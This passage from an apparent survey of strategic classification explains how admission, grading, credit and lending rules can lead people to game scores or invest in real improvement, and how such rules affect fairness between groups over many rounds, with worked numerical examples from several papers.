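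Both goals hold if the college withholds grades and sets a high enough threshold for everyone. The average admitted student in each group is then worth hiring, so the employer hires them all. Kannan, Roth and Ziani note that several top business schools withhold grades. Less selective colleges can't copy them, because the threshold must be high enough for the most demanding employer. For hiring costs up to 1.5, the threshold would have to be 2.42, which would admit 4 per cent of group B and 16 per cent of group A. Neither goal restricts how many people from each group get in.

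When grades are informative and employers' costs vary over a range, the college can't meet even one of the goals unless it admits nobody. The separate thresholds in the table work only for a cost of 1. An employer with a cost of 1.5 would require a grade of 1.56 from group B and 1.44 from group A. For every employer in the range to ignore group membership, admitted students would need to have the same distribution of types in both groups. The college can't achieve this by admitting people above a threshold, because students with very high types almost always get in and are far more common in group A.

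Students' types never change in this model. College teaches them nothing that employers value, and they don't study harder at school when their chances of admission improve. The model therefore leaves out the main ways affirmative action might close the gap between the groups. It may also make withholding grades look better than it is, since students who could choose how hard to work would have less reason to work once they were in college. Kannan, Roth and Ziani also assume that exams and grades are unbiased. If the exam underrated group B, the members who got in would have higher types than their scores suggested.

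Applicants who can adapt to the tests may find several stages easier to game than one. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) compares tests in sequence with a single test that combines their requirements. Suppose one interviewer scores candidates on experience plus ten times their boldness, another scores them on experience minus ten times their boldness, and each requires 10 points. Changing either quality by one unit takes one unit of effort. A candidate who starts at zero on both and must satisfy both interviewers at once needs 10 units of experience, which takes 10 units of effort. If the interviews are on different days, the candidate can raise their boldness to 1 for the first and lower it to −1 for the second, which takes 3 units of effort in total.

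### A student who counts later rounds

Repeated assessment can also make honest work more attractive. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) gives the example of a teacher who grades a student on a weighted average of test and homework scores. The student has one unit of effort per round. Copying on the test adds 3 to the test score, copying homework adds 3 to the homework score, and studying adds 1 to both. In a single round, studying adds 1 to the average whatever the weights, while copying on the part that counts for more adds at least 1.5, so no choice of weights leads the student to study.

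Suppose there are three rounds with equal weights, and knowledge carries over. Studying in the first round adds 1 to the average in all three rounds, and studying in the second adds 1 in the last two. Copying adds 1.5 only in the round when it happens. A far-sighted student, who wants the highest total, therefore studies twice and copies in the last round, while a short-sighted student copies every time. With more rounds, the far-sighted student spends a larger share of them studying, but still copies at the end.

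Whether studying is worthwhile also depends on how much the student retains. If only a tenth of what the student learns carries over to each later round, studying is worthwhile only when at least five more rounds remain.

Harris and colleagues prove that the teacher needs only weighted averages. With suitable weights in each round, the teacher can induce any pattern of effort that is possible under a rule that never penalises better work. But the teacher must commit to all the weights in advance, and the student must know them and care equally about every round. The result also assumes that knowledge never fades after the first loss.

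### Promotion and relegation

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) adds impatience and fading skills. Applicants move through levels with increasing rewards, such as credit products ranging from a low-limit credit card to a mortgage. In each round, they can invest in their skill, game the score, or both. Those who reach the next level's threshold move up, and those who fall below their current level's threshold move down.

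Let c⁺ and c⁻ be the costs of raising the score by one unit through investing and through gaming, with gaming cheaper. A fraction γ of a person's skill remains after each round, and the person values a reward in the next round at β times the same reward now. Applicants choose their efforts to maximise

Σ βᵗ (reward in round t − c⁺ × investment − c⁻ × gaming).

One unit of investment now leaves γ units for the next round, which saves the applicant later effort worth βγc⁺ today. The long-run cost of investing is therefore (1 − βγ)c⁺. If this is higher than c⁻, applicants never invest, whatever the thresholds are.

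Suppose investing costs 0.8, gaming costs 0.4, and people retain 80 per cent of their skill. An applicant who ignores the future will game, because it costs less. If an applicant's β is 0.8, investing effectively costs 0.29, so a well-designed set of levels can make investing worthwhile. Investing is effectively cheaper than gaming whenever β is above 0.625. This matters for fairness because people who urgently need money may have good reason to put little weight on the future. If they are concentrated in one group, the same levels could lead most of that group to game and most of the other to invest.

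The thresholds must be right even when people are patient. With a single threshold in the middle range, applicants just below it invest in improving, those further away game, and those very far away do nothing. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, however, people just below the threshold gamed and those further away improved. The results differ because that model treated improving as one large step that took a fixed amount of effort, whereas here the effort rises with the distance.

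A series of levels works better if each level helps people to improve, for instance through better teaching. Huang and colleagues call this a leg-up. Suppose every level above the first adds another 0.1 to a person's skill per round. At the third level, someone with a skill of 1 loses 0.2 per round and gets 0.2 back, so they can stay there without further effort. The gain and loss also balance at a skill of 0.5 on the second level and 1.5 on the fourth. If the decision-maker uses these values as its thresholds, applicants need to make an effort only once for each step. If the thresholds were further apart, applicants would have to keep working to hold their place. If the thresholds were closer together, applicants could game their way up and rely on the leg-up to keep them there.

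For this design to work, a level's reward over all future rounds must at least cover the cost of reaching it honestly. With β at 0.8, an extra reward of 0.08 per round is worth 0.4 in total, which exactly covers the cost of 0.5 units of investment. Gaming must also cost at least 0.38 per unit. Huang and colleagues prove that applicants can reach any level without gaming under these conditions. The result depends on every new level adding as much help as the last, however high people climb, and few schools or banks could provide that.

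Without a leg-up, there is a limit to how much skill the levels can sustain. The paper's upper bound is

r / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)²c⁺),

where r is the extra reward per level. Raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles this bound, while raising γ by the same amount quadruples it. Helping people to retain what they have learned may therefore do more than persuading them to be patient.

Overestimating either quality, β or γ, is dangerous for the decision-maker. Huang and colleagues simulated a decision-maker that misjudged applicants, using starting scores from real credit data but invented costs. Overestimating β by 10 per cent reduced the decision-maker's utility by 33 per cent, and 28 per cent of applicants were gaming at the end. Overestimating γ by 10 per cent reduced its utility by 82 per cent and led all applicants to game. Underestimating either by as much as 30 per cent barely reduced its utility.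 A decision-maker that is unsure of these values should therefore set less ambitious thresholds.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, by the same researchers, makes promotion and demotion random and lets the classifier withhold a decision when it is unsure. It compares an applicant who only invests with one who only games, each choosing what is best for the current round. If the steps between levels are small, the investor spends most of the time near the top, while the gamer's skill falls to zero. The investor can also be better off on average, even though gaming costs less. But the difference in the main simulation was small (0.75 per unit for gaming against 0.80 for investing), and the proof fails if the difference is large. The proof also doesn't cover applicants who plan ahead. In a simulation, their best strategy sometimes involved more investing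 than gaming, but the theory of that case is still open.

### When applicants' patience causes trouble

If the decision-maker is still learning, far-sighted applicants may try to mislead it. A regular borrower who games the score heavily gives the lender a reason to tighten its rule, so a patient borrower might game it less at first to keep the rule lenient. The decision-maker can limit this problem by waiting before it uses what it learns, as in *Learning to Lead*. Haghtalab and colleagues show that if every observation arrives D rounds late, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an applicant will sacrifice at most β^D/(1 − β) in any round to influence later ones.

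If β rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the delay needed to limit the sacrifice to about 0.05 rises from 50 rounds to about 760. So the patience that makes levels work also slows learning where to set them. For classification, the bound on the decision-maker's regret grows as the three-quarters power of the number of rounds, so 16 times as many rounds make the bound eight times as large.

This problem is probably small in consumer lending. The model has a single applicant who applies repeatedly, but a real borrower is one among thousands, hardly affects the lender's next rule, and may apply only a few times. The problem would matter more for a business that borrows every month from the same small lender.

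### A lender that invests in its borrowers

Decision-makers can be patient too. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it needs a repayment chance of at least 80 per cent to break even. As in an earlier example, repaying raises the borrower's score by 1 and defaulting lowers it by 2. A loan to someone with a 70 per cent chance of repaying loses the lender 0.5 on average but raises the borrower's expected score by 0.1. A short-sighted lender would refuse the loan, but a patient one might make it if higher scores mean better repayment.

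Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, examine when this is worthwhile. Their fairness constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after lending. The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible profit that the lender must give up in the worst case. In a single round, this share can approach 100 per cent as the permitted difference shrinks, even if the groups start almost identical.

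Over many rounds, the price can fall close to zero. A lender that funds people whose scores should rise will lose money on some of them at first. If they climb to the top score, where everyone repays, the early losses are negligible next to the later profits. Jabbari and Wang describe the loss as a "down payment". Like the quota for temporary jobs, this policy trades worse results now for a better pool of people later.

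Whether a real lender would accept early losses depends on how much it values later rounds. If a borrower costs it 0.5 per round for ten rounds and then earns it 1 per round indefinitely, the loans are worthwhile only if the lender values each round at more than about 90 per cent of the one before. The lender must also keep the borrower. If a competitor wins the customer with a cheaper offer after ten rounds, the first lender does not recover its losses.

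The proofs also need strong assumptions. In one version, the score changes after every loan, and everyone the lender funds must have only a tiny chance of default, which rules out the borrower with a 70 per cent chance of repaying. In the other, borrowers take many loans before each change in their score. With the score changes above and 100 rounds, they would need about 70 loans per change. In both versions, the fairness target must also be loose enough to allow for differences among the people the lender never funds.

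Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, under conditions that didn't meet all of these assumptions. Investing produced more total utility than a short-sighted policy and two policies with fairness constraints, and it reduced the gap between the groups. But the starting scores were synthetic, and the researchers used real credit scores only in single-round tests.

### Learning a far-sighted rule

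These lenders know how people's scores will respond to a loan, but the decision-maker in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) has to find this out. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns which ones lead to good results over time. In the experiments, an action is a pair of thresholds, one for each group. The algorithm maximises total reward over a fixed number of rounds while keeping total unfairness below a limit.

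The main comparison is with a short-sighted decision-maker that refits its rule every round, much like the one in the model of repeated investment decisions. Some versions also include a penalty for unfairness in the current round. In 150-round simulations using American census data, the short-sighted rules produced unequal qualification rates and earned less in the long run. One such rule, which penalised differences in acceptance rates, increasingly violated demographic parity. The far-sighted algorithms led to high qualification rates in both groups.

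To achieve this, they gave up some reward at the start. In a second environment, accepting more people lowered later qualification rates, so the far-sighted algorithm rejected some early applicants whom the short-sighted one accepted. The investment model from earlier shows how giving up early reward can increase the total. Suppose that half of a group is qualified and the reward is the share of all applicants who are both qualified and accepted. Accepting everyone earns 0.50 in the first round, but then nobody invests, so it earns nothing in the second. A rule with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent earns only 0.40 in the first round, but 70 per cent of applicants are qualified in the second, and the rule earns 0.56.

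The comparison may overstate the advantage of looking ahead. Yin and colleagues used the same reward in their main experiments, and it doesn't penalize accepting unqualified people, so accepting everyone is the best choice in any single round. A short-sighted lender that loses money on defaults would be more careful.

Yin and colleagues prove that, for one of their two algorithms, the total reward lost compared with the best policy and the total unfairness beyond the limit both grow at most as √K, up to logarithmic factors. K is the number of episodes, each a complete run of many rounds. The proof assumes that rewards and changes in the population are linear in a known set of features. In the experiments, a neural network estimated suitable features beforehand.

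The episodes make this guarantee very hard to use in practice. The algorithm learns by repeating the whole process, each time from a new starting point. If one round took a month, an episode of 100 rounds would last more than eight years. A lender also can't return its customers to where they began.

The limit on unfairness also applies to the total, so fair treatment in later rounds can make up for unfair treatment in earlier ones. The second algorithm, which has no guarantee, is designed to do this by giving fairness more weight as time passes. But the people it rejects unfairly in the first year may not be the ones who benefit in the tenth. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that such sacrifices may be hard to justify to those affected. They add that only a trial on real people, which might be unethical, could truly validate the approach.
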